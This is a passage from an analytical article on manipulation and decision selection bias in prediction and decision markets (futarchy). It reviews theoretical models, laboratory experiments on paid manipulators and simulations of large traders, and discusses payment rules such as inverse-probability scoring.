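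The price becomes much less accurate if the second trader is unsure whether the first has a stake. Suppose he knows only that one trader in ten is a manufacturer and the rest are neutral. A neutral trader with strong evidence moves the price to exactly 70 cents, since she gains nothing by paying extra to be believed. A manufacturer with weak evidence can now copy her. If manufacturers always move the price to 70 cents, the second trader's best response is to lower it to about 66. That is four points too low when the evidence was strong and 36 points too high when a manufacturer was bluffing. The bluff is still profitable at 66 cents, because it adds about $455,000 in sales and loses $339,000 in trading.

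Chen, Gao and colleagues prove that if the manufacturer's stake is large enough, no equilibrium can separate the neutral trader with strong evidence from the bluffing manufacturer. A small chance of a hidden stake therefore does harm that a publicly known stake may not. This is a better reason to make OldTek's chief executive trade under his own name than the hope that others will bet against him, but such a rule requires the company to identify everyone with a large stake.

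A trader's stake can also come from a bet in another market. In 2010, Dimitrov and Sami studied traders who are active in two linked markets and may misreport in the first to profit in the second. According to Chen, Gao and colleagues, this work establishes some properties of the traders' payoffs in equilibrium but does not work out how they would trade. Such stakes are hard for a decision market to handle because traders can choose their size. If a fund expects OldTek's shares to fall when the company keeps its chief executive, it can bet against the shares first and then push for him to stay. The more it bets, the more it can afford to spend on the push. A market maker with a fixed L may deter a trader whose stake has a known size, but the size of this kind of stake is not known in advance.

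### Letting people vote as well as forecast

Wanting a particular decision is often legitimate. Residents who would live next to a new road should have some say in whether the town builds it, but they may be tempted to lie about its effect on everyone else. Monroe and Waggoner (2024), in *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions*, separate forecasting from voting. Participants first forecast how much each project would benefit or harm outsiders, for example through carbon emissions, and then buy votes for and against the projects.

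Votes get more expensive as a person buys more of them. Someone who casts a votes on a project pays c × a², where c is a constant that the organiser sets. If the votes on project k add up to Aₖ, the organiser chooses it with probability

pₖ = e^(Aₖ) / Σⱼ e^(Aⱼ)

The organiser also votes on behalf of outsiders, following the forecasts. Every project has some chance of being chosen, so the organiser can use inverse-probability scoring, and nobody can raise their expected forecasting profit by influencing the vote.

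A participant may still distort the forecasts to help her favourite project. But as in the studio owner's case, she will not give up more forecasting profit than the decision is worth to her, and under the quadratic score the profit she loses grows with the square of the distortion. If nobody has a large stake, a large distortion isn't worthwhile for anyone, and the final vote can tolerate small ones.

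For two projects, Monroe and Waggoner prove that in equilibrium the expected total benefit is at least this fraction of what the better project would bring:

1 − 2α/T − (4/T)^(2/5)

T is the total benefit of the better project, including its expected benefit to outsiders, divided by the largest benefit that any one participant gets from either project. The number α is the most the final forecasts can be off, as a multiple of that largest individual benefit. The organiser can lower α by making the forecasting market more liquid. When α is 1, the guarantee is as follows.

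| T | Guaranteed share of the best possible benefit |
|---|---|
| 100 | 70% |
| 1,000 | 89% |
| 10,000 | 96% |
| 1,000,000 | 99% |

The guarantee is reassuring for a city of a million people who each have a modest stake, but it offers little assurance when one company stands to receive a tenth of the total benefit, because the formula then guarantees only 11%.

The proof also considers only one participant changing her behaviour at a time, so it does not cover an industry whose members agree to act together. It assumes that participants know how much each project is worth to all of them, and that their private evidence concerns only outsiders. For forecasting markets, it also assumes that the last trader knows everything the traders know between them. Under that assumption, a manipulator can distort the final price but cannot keep information from reaching the market, whereas the manufacturer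 in the flu example could.

### Whether manipulators attract correction

Hanson and Ryan Oprea argue in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (2009) that a trader with a stake may help the market, whereas the models above all treat her as a problem. They start from a standard model of financial markets in which informed traders profit from people who trade for reasons unrelated to an asset's value. They add a manipulator who wants the price to be near some target, and who minds more and more as the price moves away from it. The other traders do not know exactly what the target is.

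The manipulator's average target has no effect on the price. If traders expect him to add about ten cents, they trade against him until the price falls back by that amount. But they cannot predict whether he will aim a little higher or lower than usual, and this part of his trading acts as random noise. Noise makes prices less accurate at first, but it also makes accurate information more profitable, because informed traders can win the manipulator's money by betting against the errors he causes. More people then investigate, and Hanson and Oprea show that the price can be more accurate on average than it would have been without him.

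Hanson's blog post *Rah Price Manipulators* concludes that rich manipulators with legislative agendas would be good for betting markets on climate change, at least "if most anyone can play". *Deep-pocketed Manipulators Are a Prediction Market's Friend*, a post on the blog Knowledge Problem, agrees about the long run but questions how anyone can tell a manipulator from a rich trader with a very different estimate. Until traders can do so, any price might be the result of manipulation.

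The argument fits ordinary prediction markets better than decision markets, because correcting a price in a decision market is not always profitable. Suppose that OldTek uses the max rule and that the true chances are 45% for "keep" and 60% for "dismiss". If the chief executive pushes the "dismiss" price down to 44 cents and another trader pushes it back up to 60, the company dismisses him and the bets stand. The other trader expects to make $512 at his expense, as Hanson would predict. But if the chief executive pushes the "keep" price up to 61 cents, a trader who only pushes it back down earns nothing, as in the marketing example, because the company then dismisses him and the exchange cancels every "keep" trade. The chief executive gets his money back too, so he can try again.

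Inverse-probability scoring restores the profit from an honest correction, but making the correction takes a lot of capital. If OldTek takes the action with the lower price 1% of the time, a trader who sells "keep" from 61 back to 45 cents has to deposit $300,800 for an expected profit of $512. Wang and Pfeiffer's securities would cut the deposit to $3,008, but the trader would lose all of it 99.45% of the time. Hanson and Oprea's *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (2004), an earlier version of the theory, assumes that traders are risk-neutral. Risk-neutral traders would take either bet, but few real traders seem likely to do so for $512.

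The two theories also seem to disagree about uncertainty. In Hanson and Oprea's theory, uncertainty about exactly what a manipulator wants can improve the price, while in Chen, Gao and colleagues' theory, uncertainty about whether a trader has a stake destroys information. The difference lies mostly in who has the evidence. In Hanson and Oprea's account, a manipulator's trades are unrelated to the truth, which other people can find out if they have enough reason to look. In the flu example, the manufacturer has evidence that nobody else can get, so the second trader can only guess at what its trades mean. Hanson and Oprea's argument is most convincing for questions that many outsiders can research, such as the effect of a well-studied tax. It is weakest in the case of OldTek's chief executive, who knows more about his own plans than anyone who might bet against him.

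Other traders also need time to respond. The studio owner's push works because she trades last, and neither money nor research helps someone who sees her trade after the deadline. Hanson suggests requiring one price to stay clearly ahead for most of a week. This would help because she would have to keep pushing for as long as others kept correcting her. Under inverse-probability scoring, each round costs her another Lg²/4 on average. If she expected to need twenty rounds to keep B in front, an L of 80V, rather than 1,600V, would deter her. This assumes that there are twenty traders, or one very patient one, with enough money to keep betting against her and good reason to think she is wrong about B.

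## Whether conditional prices show what a decision would cause

A conditional price can mislead even when every trader is honest and nobody has a stake in the decision. Suppose OldTek uses its markets only for advice. People bet on whether the shares will be above $50 in a year, and the board makes its own decision about the chief executive. The directors know whether OldTek's largest customer is about to leave. Traders don't know, and they put the chance at 50%.

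| Largest customer | Probability | Chance of shares above $50 if he stays | Chance if he goes | Chance that the board dismisses him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying | 50% | 70% | 80% | 20% |
| Leaving | 50% | 20% | 30% | 80% |

Dismissing him raises the chance by ten percentage points whatever the customer does. The chance averaged over the two rows is 45% if he stays and 55% if he goes, so the board should dismiss him.

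But a contract in the "dismiss" market stands only if the board dismisses him, which it mostly does when the customer is leaving. A dismissal therefore raises the probability that the customer is leaving from 50% to 80%, and the contract is worth

0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 80 = 40 cents

A contract in the "keep" market is worth

0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 70 = 60 cents

Both prices are accurate, because across many similar companies the shares would end above $50 after 40% of dismissals and 60% of decisions to keep the chief executive. But anyone who treats the prices as advice will keep him, which is the worse action. A trader who understands that dismissal helps, and therefore buys "dismiss" contracts at 55 cents, loses an average of 15 cents on each contract that isn't cancelled.

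Hanson calls this decision selection bias. Statisticians write the 40% as P(above $50 | dismiss), the probability given the news that the board dismissed him. They write the 55% as P(above $50 | do(dismiss)), the probability if someone dismisses him regardless of the customer. The first is called an evidential reading of the action and the second a causal reading, after two philosophical theories of rational choice. Those theories usually agree about everyday decisions. A board that already knows about its customer learns nothing more from its own vote, but outsiders learn a good deal from it.

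### Early warnings

Hanson says he discussed the bias in a talk in October 1999, and the slides for his *Conditional Markets* list it first among potential problems. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015), a post on the forum LessWrong, put the problem more generally.

In its example, voters choose between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush while Kim Jong-un threatens a nuclear attack. There are seven equally likely states of the world, and an attack follows in two of them whoever wins the election, so the choice has no effect. But Clinton wins in three of the seven and Bush in the other four, with one attack in each group. The conditional probability of an attack is therefore 1/3 given a Clinton win and 1/4 given a Bush win, so the prices favour Bush. Everyone in the example knows that the choice makes no difference, so better-informed traders would not help.

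One reader objected that the gap disappears if people know Kim's fate before the election. Anders_H replied that the order of events matters, because people trade before the event that affects both the vote and the outcome.

He considered two solutions. The first was to run separate markets for every combination of hidden facts, but ten yes-or-no facts and two candidates would require 2,048 markets, and trades would stand in only one of them. People would also disagree about which facts to include. The second was a binding promise to choose the president by the closing prices alone, which he believed would work in theory.

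Dynomight (2022), in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, found a real example in a play-money market. Its price put the chance of a nuclear launch that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine. Other prices gave a 5% chance of a no-fly zone and a 6% chance of a launch overall, which implies

(0.06 − 0.05 × 0.18) / 0.95 = 5.4%

without a no-fly zone. Dynomight, a pseudonymous blogger, thinks that the gap probably reflects the risk of NATO and Russian planes clashing. But the prices would look the same if a no-fly zone were harmless in itself and merely revealed that NATO's leaders were in an aggressive mood.

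### When the price makes the decision

A binding promise works at OldTek if traders cannot learn about the customer before the deadline. The board's knowledge then no longer affects the choice, so a dismissal is not evidence about the customer, and the prices are 45 and 55 cents. The problem returns when traders expect new information that could change the choice.

In a 2022 post, Dynomight considers a blogger who will read a banned commenter's appeal only if a market gives it more than a 25% chance of succeeding. Suppose the price is 30 cents and a trader thinks it should be 20. If she sells and is right, other traders will probably come to agree, the price will fall below 25 cents, and the exchange will cancel her bet. If she is wrong, the price will stay up and she will lose money. So pessimists stay out, and the price remains too high.

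Dynomight's later version of the argument used two coins, and Bolton Bailey turned it into an actual market. In Dynomight's account of the design, which Hanson quotes, coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads or always lands tails, with a 59% chance that it is the heads coin. Traders learn which it is 24 hours before the markets close. The organiser then flips the coin with the higher price, pays $1 per contract if it lands heads, and cancels the other market.

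Everyone knew that A was the better coin to flip, but before the announcement they sensibly bid B far above A. If B turned out to be the heads coin, its price would rise and a contract would pay $1. If it turned out to be the tails coin, its price would collapse and buyers would get their money back. Even if the final prices picked the wrong coin 10% of the time, a contract on B would be worth about 93 cents.

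Dynomight acknowledged that the prices at the close reflected what each flip would cause. The rule also works well, since waiting for the announcement gives an 84% chance of heads. Bailey's market shows that traders respond to the bias as the theory predicts, but the high early price would have done harm only if someone had acted on it.

Dynomight then changed the rules so that each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the markets close at once and a 1 in 30 chance that traders learn about coin B. On average, out of 200 runs in which B starts ahead, the markets close first in 100, and the organiser flips B and gets 59 heads. In the other 100, traders learn about B first, and the organiser flips it only in the 59 runs where it is the heads coin. That makes 118 heads in 159 flips, so a contract on B is worth 74 cents, against 60 for A. B therefore stays ahead, and whenever the markets close first,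 the organiser flips B even though A is more likely to land heads.

The loss from the mistake is only one percentage point here, but it can be much larger. By the same arithmetic, B would stay ahead of A even if B had only a 43% chance of being the heads coin.

Hanson accepts that both designs produce biased prices and that relying on them would be a mistake. He considers the flaw minor because both designs follow the same avoidable sequence: traders set a price, information arrives, and then someone makes the decision. His advice is "Don't do that." If the right moment is uncertain, he would hold a new decision market at each possible moment, with "wait" as a third option. In the coin example, "A now" would trade at 60 cents, "B now" at 59 and "wait" at about 72, so the organiser would wait if possible and flip A if not. Many of the trades would be cancelled, because each day needs three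 markets and it takes 15 days on average for either the close or the announcement to arrive.

Hanson also argues in *Decision Selection Bias* that the problem is rare. He imagines a board that knows exactly what shares like OldTek's would be worth with and without the chief executive, while traders know only that the two values lie somewhere inside an oval on a graph. The conditional prices favor the wrong action for one carefully chosen oval, but not for most of the others he tries. However, his board always takes the action that is better for the share price, whereas OldTek's tends to dismiss its chief executive when the company is in trouble, whether or not dismissal helps most then. His ovals give little evidence of how often real boards behave like OldTek's.

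### Settling the bets at random

Another reply, *No, Futarchy Doesn't Have This EDT Flaw* (EDT is evidential decision theory), proposes a different design. In 99.9% of cases the exchange cancels every bet, and the decision maker may use the prices however she likes. In the other 0.1% she picks an action at random and the bets stand. At OldTek, a random dismissal gives no evidence about the customer, so the prices are 45 and 55 cents. Dynomight had suggested the same design in 2022, using a twenty-sided die and a coin toss.

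This removes the bias, but anyone who proposes it accepts that ordinary futarchy is biased. The post adds that real decision makers already act a little randomly, so ordinary prices partly reflect causal effects anyway. That seems optimistic. A manager who overrules the market often does so because she knows something traders don't, and her choice is then the kind of evidence that causes the bias.

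With two actions, the randomization in this design makes the decision maker take the wrong one only about once in 2,000 decisions. Attracting traders is harder. The post notes that nobody will spend an hour researching a question for a 0.1% chance at a $10,000 subsidy. It suggests offering $10 million, which the sponsor gets back if the bets are cancelled. Its rough guess is that an insurer would take on the risk for about $10,010. Commenters doubted that anyone would tie up so much money for so little. One suggested opening a thousand markets and announcing that bets will stand in only one, picked at random, so that traders can use the same money in all of them. That could work for a government with a thousand decisions to make, but not for a company with only one.

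Rare settlement also benefits a trader with a stake, because she gets her decision almost every time and rarely pays for her false bets. In the marketing example, deterring the studio owner took a market with an L of about 1,600V under inverse-probability scoring. If each campaign's market has only a 1 in 2,000 chance of settling, and payments are otherwise ordinary, deterring her takes an L of about 3.2 million V. The sponsor's average cost need not rise, because it rarely has to pay out on such a market, but honest traders still need deposits large enough to oppose the owner.

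Some decisions cannot be randomised. A company that wants to know what would happen if Apple sued it cannot make Apple decide at random. For elections, Hanson has suggested letting bets stand only if the vote is almost tied, so that chance more or less decides the winner. Dynomight replies that a near tie can itself change what follows. If one candidate would respond to a narrow defeat with riots, the market would make the opponent look dangerous.

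Hanson now favours a less demanding version for futarchy, randomly rejecting 5% of the changes that it would otherwise adopt. He expects this to give good estimates of what happens without a change. A reader objected that bets on rejection would have to stand only when the rejection was random, and OldTek's numbers support this objection. If the company randomly blocks 5% of dismissals but lets every "keep" bet stand, random or not, the "keep" price falls only from 60 to 58.6 cents, because the board itself chose to keep most of the chief executives who stay.

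With the reader's correction, a "keep" bet stands only when the board wanted to dismiss him and the draw blocked it. The customer is leaving in 80% of those cases, so the "keep" price is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 70 = 30 cents. The "dismiss" price is 40 cents, and the ten-cent difference is the true effect of dismissing him. But a "keep" bet now stands only 2.5% of the time. When the board wants a dismissal, the one-in-twenty chance of blocking it also lowers the chance of success by half a percentage point. The method gives no estimate for changes that would never have passed.

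### Whether any payment rule can work

Some critics claim that no payment rule can reward traders for causal knowledge while also letting anyone act on it. They argue that if prices influence the choice in a predictable way, traders will take that influence into account, and prices will again reflect what the decision is evidence of rather than what it would cause.

The claim is correct for the max rule and for any rule that refunds the bets on an action if its price ends too low. These rules lack full support, so Chen and colleagues' theorem already rules out a strictly proper payment for them.

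But inverse-probability scoring does work when every action has some chance. Suppose the organiser of the coin market flips the higher-priced coin 99% of the time and the other one 1% of the time, and a trader buys a contract on B for u dollars before the announcement. If B is the heads coin, it ends up ahead, and after the division by 0.99 she expects to gain 1 − u. If it is the tails coin, the organiser flips it only 1% of the time but multiplies her loss by 100, so she expects to lose u. Her overall expectation is

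0.59(1 − u) − 0.41u = 0.59 − u

The contract is worth 59 cents, B's true chance of landing heads, even though the organiser follows the prices 99% of the time, so the general claim is false. Dynomight's 2022 post contains a payment rule of this kind. The blogger reads every appeal priced above 25% and a random tenth of the rest, for which the stakes are ten times as high.

The calculation works only if the choice depends on nothing except the prices and the random draw. If OldTek's directors sometimes overrule both because of what they know about the customer, the company will divide by the wrong probabilities and the bias will return. The trader also has to deposit $59 to buy a 59-cent contract.

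### Telling traders what the board knows

Hanson's older remedy is to give traders the decision maker's information, either by publishing it or by allowing people who have it to trade. If everyone knows that OldTek's customer is leaving, the prices are 20 cents for "keep" and 30 for "dismiss". If everyone knows that the customer is staying, the prices are 70 and 80. "Dismiss" is ten cents higher in both cases.

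Publishing the information would reveal that OldTek is about to lose its largest customer, which could do more damage than a bad decision about the chief executive. Letting directors trade gives them a stake in their own vote. A director who knows that the customer is leaving and sells "keep" contracts at 45 cents expects to make 25 cents on each, but only if the board keeps the chief executive. Like the junior employee, he profits from the worse decision. The company could bar directors who trade from voting, but it would lose the votes of those who know most.

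The company can also leave less time for information to arrive. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson recommends measuring prices over a short, announced period and paying extra for information just beforehand, so that news comes out before the measurement starts. This conflicts with his advice on manipulation, to require a clear lead for most of a week so that other traders have time to respond. News that could change the choice may well arrive during that week, and earlier prices will already reflect that possibility. But a short period makes it easier for the studio owner to win by moving the price at the last minute. A long period suits a question on which no news is due, and a short one is safer when a court ruling or a customer's decision is imminent and nobody has much to gain from the choice.

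### Profiting from the bias

A trader who recognises the bias may prefer to profit from it rather than correct it. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* discusses organisations that issue tradable tokens and adopt a proposal if the token is worth at least 2% more in the "pass" market than in the "fail" market. Suppose the token trades at 99 cents in the "pass" market and $1 in the "fail" market, and a trader knows that the proposal is harmful. She can buy "pass" tokens, which helps the proposal, and leave an automatic order to sell them at $1.02, the price at which it would pass. If good news or excitement raises the price to $1.02, she makes three cents per token. If the proposal fails, she gets her money back. Her main risk is that the proposal passes because the "fail" price drops, which would leave her holding tokens she knows to be overpriced.

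A proposer can exploit the bias by choosing when to submit a proposal or by keeping its details secret. In one of the post's examples, a proposer asks for $750,000 to arrange trading services for the token and says that the terms must stay confidential. The services are worth only $150,000. A sceptic could sell "pass" tokens at $1.02. She thinks there is a 60% chance that the deal is bad and the tokens are worth $0.994, and a 40% chance that the secret terms are excellent and the tokens are worth $1.08. She would expect to lose 0.84 cents on each token sold, so she does not sell, even though she thinks the deal is probably bad.

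The refund rule makes her position even worse. If the bad terms leak before the deadline, the proposal fails and the exchange cancels her sale, so she earns nothing for being right. If excellent terms leak, the proposal passes and she loses six cents per token. The post proposes that reviewers reject vague proposals before trading begins, but acknowledges that those reviewers could then approve their own bad proposals and block everyone else's.

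## Laboratory experiments on manipulation

The proofs show that lying can be profitable in a decision market, but not whether real people would notice the opportunity or take it. Laboratory experiments can test this because the experimenters set the true probabilities and can compare them with the final prices. Some experiments pay traders only for good trading, while others pay a few traders to mislead everyone else, which puts those traders in much the same position as OldTek's chief executive.

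### Trading for profit alone

Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017), in *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, built a decision market around two urns. Each urn held 100 balls, of which either 32 or 68 were black. A computer played a decision maker who wanted to draw a black ball but did not know which urn was better. For each urn, it opened a market in contracts that paid out if a black ball was drawn, with an automated market maker based on the logarithmic score. The participants knew the contents of both urns and traded before the computer chose.

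Suppose the price for the 68-ball urn is correct, at 68, while the price for the 32-ball urn is only 10. As in the solar and wind example, a participant earns nothing for correcting the wrong price unless she also pushes the price of the better urn below 32. The computer then draws from the worse urn and cancels her false trade on the better one.

The participants were 398 Americans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each played eight rounds in about 15 minutes and earned $2.49 on average. The experimenters made lying as easy as they could. They excluded nearly half of the applicants for failing a test on the rules, and the trading screen showed the expected payout in each market. When lying was more profitable than honesty, it paid about five times as much on average. Each participant traded alone, so no one else could undo a lie.

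Each participant faced one of four decision rules. Under the first, the computer drew from both urns, and under the second, it tossed a coin to choose one, so lying could not affect the choice under either rule. The third was the max rule. Under the fourth, the computer could draw from either urn but was more likely to draw from the one with the higher price, and this likelihood increased with the price difference.

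| Decision rule | Participants | Wrong urn had the higher price | Computer drew from the wrong urn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw from both urns | 67 | 17.4% | – |
| Coin toss | 85 | 18.9% | 50.0% |
| Probabilistic | 134 | 21.5% | 40.2% |
| Max rule | 112 | 21.8% | 21.8% |

In the first two rows, traders who knew the right answer and had no incentive to lie still left the wrong urn with the higher price more than one time in six. Most of the errors therefore came from trading mistakes, and manipulation added only about three or four percentage points to the error rate.

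The manipulation does seem deliberate, though. In the half of the rounds where lying paid, the combined error in the two prices was about 33 points when the computer drew from both urns, and the max rule and the probabilistic rule each added almost 6 points (standard error about 2.6). In the other half, the decision rule made no detectable difference. The effect may be small because honest trading is a strong habit. Teschner and colleagues admit that they felt tempted to trade honestly in their own practice runs.

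Teschner and colleagues conclude that a decision maker should prefer the max rule, since the probabilistic rule did not reduce manipulation and led to nearly twice as many wrong draws. However, they describe only ordinary payments from whichever market stands, and randomness does not remove the incentive to lie unless the payments are adjusted for it, so their result does not count against inverse-probability scoring.

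The probabilistic rule was also far more random than the theory requires. Prices were wrong 21.5% of the time, but the computer chose the wrong urn 40.2% of the time, so it must have gone against the prices in about a third of the rounds. If it had done so in only 1% of rounds, the same prices would have led to the wrong urn about 22% of the time, hardly worse than under the max rule. If better payments had also removed the manipulation, the figure could have fallen to about 19.5%.

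### Adding a second trader

Teschner and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 186 people trading in pairs, under either the coin toss or the max rule. Both traders in a pair knew what was in the urns. After the first round they had two minutes to trade, with a clock on the screen, so either could still try to make a misleading trade in the last second. The max rule no longer made prices measurably worse, and Teschner and colleagues concluded that a second trader eliminates manipulation.

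The results don't support such a strong conclusion. The paper's regressions imply the following rates for an average round in which lying paid.

| Traders | Wrong urn ahead under the coin toss | Wrong urn ahead under the max rule |
|---|---|---|
| One | 21% | 27% |
| Two | 24% | 27% |

Under the max rule, the wrong urn ranked first just as often with two traders as with one. Under the coin toss, pairs made more mistakes than single traders, which narrowed the gap between the rules. Pairs also made larger pricing errors, and Teschner and colleagues suspect that having an opponent and a clock made people anxious.

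The experiment with pairs was also much smaller, with 283 rounds in which lying was profitable, compared with 1,548 for single traders. The max rule's estimated effect on the combined pricing error was −0.6 points, with a standard error of 5, which doesn't rule out an increase of 6 points like the one for single traders. A second trader may well discourage manipulation, but this experiment was too small to show whether that happens.

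All the participants were decision-agnostic, and their earnings varied by only about 50 cents around the average. Pairs showed no sign of learning to manipulate over eight rounds. Among single traders, the wrong urn came out ahead more often in later rounds when lying paid. This may be a sign of learning, but the increase was not clearly larger than under the rules that didn't reward lying. A real trader could have months to practise and much more to gain. Teschner and colleagues think that most people in a company's market would know the business but not the tricks of trading. They add that a large, open market is more likely to attract a few people who know both, and a few could be enough to manipulate it.

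### Paying traders to mislead

In the earliest experiment with paid manipulators, published by Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter in 2006, the manipulators failed. The experiment used a design from the 1980s in which an asset pays one of three amounts. The experimenters tell half of the traders one of the two amounts it will not pay and tell the rest the other, so the traders know the answer together but not individually. Hanson and his co-authors also gave some traders a bonus that rose with the median trading price. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) reports that the other traders knew in which direction the bonus would push the price and allowed for it.

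A manipulator usually cares less about the price than about what people conclude from it. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues (2008) therefore added observers who could see the prices but not trade. The asset was worth either 0 or 100, and each trader had a private clue that was right two times in three. Observers earned a fixed sum for guessing the value correctly. Some traders had a target value, unrelated to the truth, and earned a bonus that rose with the share of observers who guessed that target. These traders tried to move the price, but the researchers found no evidence that observers' forecasts became less accurate.

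Deck and colleagues point out that the manipulators in both earlier experiments had fairly weak incentives. They bore their own trading losses, and because several of them wanted the same result, each would have preferred to let the others pay for it. Deck's team, which included Porter, a co-author of both earlier studies, designed its own experiment to favour the manipulator.

The experimenters again used an asset worth 0 or 100, outcomes they called White and Black, and clues that were right two times in three. In each period, eight traders had 300 units each of play money, which the experimenters later exchanged for dollars. A single manipulator had 1,200 units, a third of all the money in the market, and knew the true colour. Her pay depended only on how much the forecasters, who could watch but not trade, bet on the wrong colour. She earned $6.25 in a period if they split their bets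 evenly and $12.50 if they bet everything on the wrong colour, whatever she gained or lost by trading. The others knew that a manipulator might be active, but not in which periods.

Pooling the eight clues gives the best possible estimate of the true colour. Each clue for Black doubles the odds of Black and each clue for White halves them, so six clues for Black and two for White make the odds 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. Deck and colleagues measured how strongly the average price and the forecasters' bets each correlated with this estimate across 20 three-minute periods. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect positive linear relationship, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

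| Session | Correlation of prices with the best estimate | Correlation of forecasters' bets with the best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No manipulator | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| No manipulator, more money per trader | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Manipulator in 16 of the 20 periods | 0.02 | −0.37 to 0.08 |

The control session with more money had as much cash in the market as the manipulated periods, so the extra cash alone does not explain the collapse in accuracy. The last entry is a range because the 30 forecasters in that session came from three groups. The bets of those with experience as forecasters or traders were almost unrelated to the best estimate. The novices' bets had a correlation of −0.51 with the true colour, which is worse than guessing.

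The manipulators mostly flattened prices rather than reversing them. In periods without a manipulator, the average price was about 61 when the true colour was White and 71 when it was Black, so prices were too high for White but still higher for Black. With a manipulator, the averages were 55 for White and 59 for Black, and Deck and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between them. In one period, a manipulator took part in 82% of trades, accepting others' offers to buy and sell so that the price hardly moved. Flat prices would still harm a decision market, because choosing between two prices that carry no information is no better than choosing at random.

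The manipulators also made a trading profit in almost 70% of the periods in which they were active, though they had no reason to seek one. The ordinary traders lost an average of 9% of their starting money in those periods. These results count against the view that trading losses deter manipulation.

The main weakness of the experiment is that Deck and colleagues ran only one session of each kind. The twenty periods in a session had the same eight traders, so they are not independent tests, and the group that faced the manipulators may simply have been worse at trading. The experiment shows that a manipulator with enough money can probably ruin a market, but not how often this would happen.

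### Why the results differ

The manipulators who succeeded had more money than those who failed, and lost nothing by trading badly. Traders in an ordinary prediction market usually care about their losses, but under the max rule OldTek's chief executive could push down the "dismiss" price at no cost. He is therefore more like Deck and colleagues' manipulators than like the traders in the earlier experiments who had to pay for their attempts.

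The other traders also found it harder to correct the price. In the 2006 experiment, each trader could rule out one of the three values, and everyone knew which way the manipulators were pushing. In Deck and colleagues' market, a trader with a clue for Black could put the chance of Black at only 67%. If the price fell, she could not tell whether other traders had clues for White or a manipulator was selling. She also did not know which way the manipulator wanted to push the price.

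This resembles the flu example, where a hidden stake does more damage than a known one. The experiment does not fully test Hanson and Oprea's theory that manipulators attract better-informed traders, because each of the eight traders had one clue and could not get another.

Traders posted offers to buy or sell, and forecasters could learn from the offers that nobody had accepted as well as from the price. Manipulators took part in 57% of the trades but posted only 22% of the offers, so the unaccepted offers still reflected what the other traders believed. Offers to sell outnumbered offers to buy by an average of 4.0 when the true colour was White and by 1.9 when it was Black. The forecasters who earned the most followed this difference and largely ignored the price. Trading was also heavier with a manipulator present, at about 26 trades per period instead of 16. Deck and colleagues suggest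 treating heavy trading as a sign of possible manipulation and then looking at the unaccepted offers.

Deck and colleagues acknowledge that a manipulator who knew people were watching the offers might post false ones. A market that trades only through an automated market maker has no such offers, so observers see only the prices and the record of trades.

Teschner and colleagues' single traders benefited from knowing they would have the last move, but Deck and colleagues' manipulators succeeded without knowing this. In Deck and colleagues' experiment, forecasters could change their bets throughout each period, and one time in five the computer froze a forecaster's bet at a random moment in the last two minutes. A manipulator with a third of the money could keep pushing prices for the whole period. A random closing time is more useful against someone who has only enough money to push prices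 briefly. According to Teschner and colleagues, the American Civics Exchange, a site with monthly cash prizes, adopted a random closing time after traders moved prices just before its first deadline.

Averaging prices over a longer period is another defence against a late push, but early trades can distort the average. Veiga and Vorsatz (2008), in *Aggregation and Dissemination of Information in Experimental Asset Markets*, added a robot that bought early and sold late, whatever the price. In Deck and colleagues' account of the published study, the robot raised the average price when the asset's value was low and some of the human traders knew it, but it had no significant effect on the last price. It would therefore have distorted a decision based on the average price but not one based on the closing price. The robot also made money at the human traders' expense.

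The laboratory study closest to futarchy is Gimpel and Teschner's 2013 experiment, which used conditional markets and traders who had an outside reason to want a particular decision. Teschner and colleagues cite it, along with Deck and colleagues' study, as evidence that manipulation occurs.

### Decision makers who distrust the price

A market that resists manipulation is still of little use if decision makers don't trust its prices. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, asked participants in the role of managers to choose a policy after seeing market prices. When the market included manipulators, managers made too little use of the information still in the prices. Suspicion of manipulation also led them to choose worse policies, even when there were no manipulators.

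Some forecasters in Deck and colleagues' experiment seem to have reacted in the same way. Those who had already forecast in a session without manipulators tended to bet slightly against the price when they returned, cutting their bet on Black by about a tenth of a point for each point the price rose. This did not help them, because the price was flat rather than reliably wrong.

A board that uses a market only as advice can discount a suspicious price, but the managers in Choo and colleagues' experiment discounted prices too much. A rumour of manipulation may therefore be enough to make a board ignore the price, in which case someone who wants to preserve the status quo doesn't need to move it. A rule that binds the board to follow the price removes this danger, but it also makes the board act on false prices.

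### Simulated markets

Testing many different budgets with human traders would be expensive. In *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026) tested them with an agent-based simulation, a computer model in which artificial traders follow fixed rules. In the simulation, 100 traders bet on an election over 100 rounds. Each round, a trader receives a noisy reading of public opinion, combines it with its previous estimate and places the bet that maximises its expected utility. The price then moves according to whether traders want to buy or sell more contracts overall.

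The researchers added a "whale", a trader with a large budget that always values the contract at 60 cents, ten cents above its expected value. They varied the whale's share of the market's money and ran the model 100 times for each share. The whale needed about 40% of the money to cause a meaningful error.

That figure sounds reassuring, but it depends on how extreme the whale's valuation is. Smart and colleagues derive a simple formula for the error once the price has settled:

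price error = ρ × Δ

Here ρ is the whale's share of the money and Δ is how far its valuation is from the truth. A whale with 40% of the money and a valuation ten cents too high moves the price by only four cents. But a manipulator can move the price further by trading as if she held a much more extreme opinion. In the marketing example, the studio owner wants to lower the price of campaign A from 80 cents to 75. If the formula applied there and she traded as though A were certain to fail, Δ would be 80 cents. She would then need only 5/80, or about 6%, of the money.

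Smart and colleagues also varied how much the traders copied the market price in a market where a whale had 30% of the money. Mild copying had little effect on how quickly the price recovered. When traders relied entirely on the price and ignored their own information, the price recovered more slowly and swung back and forth.

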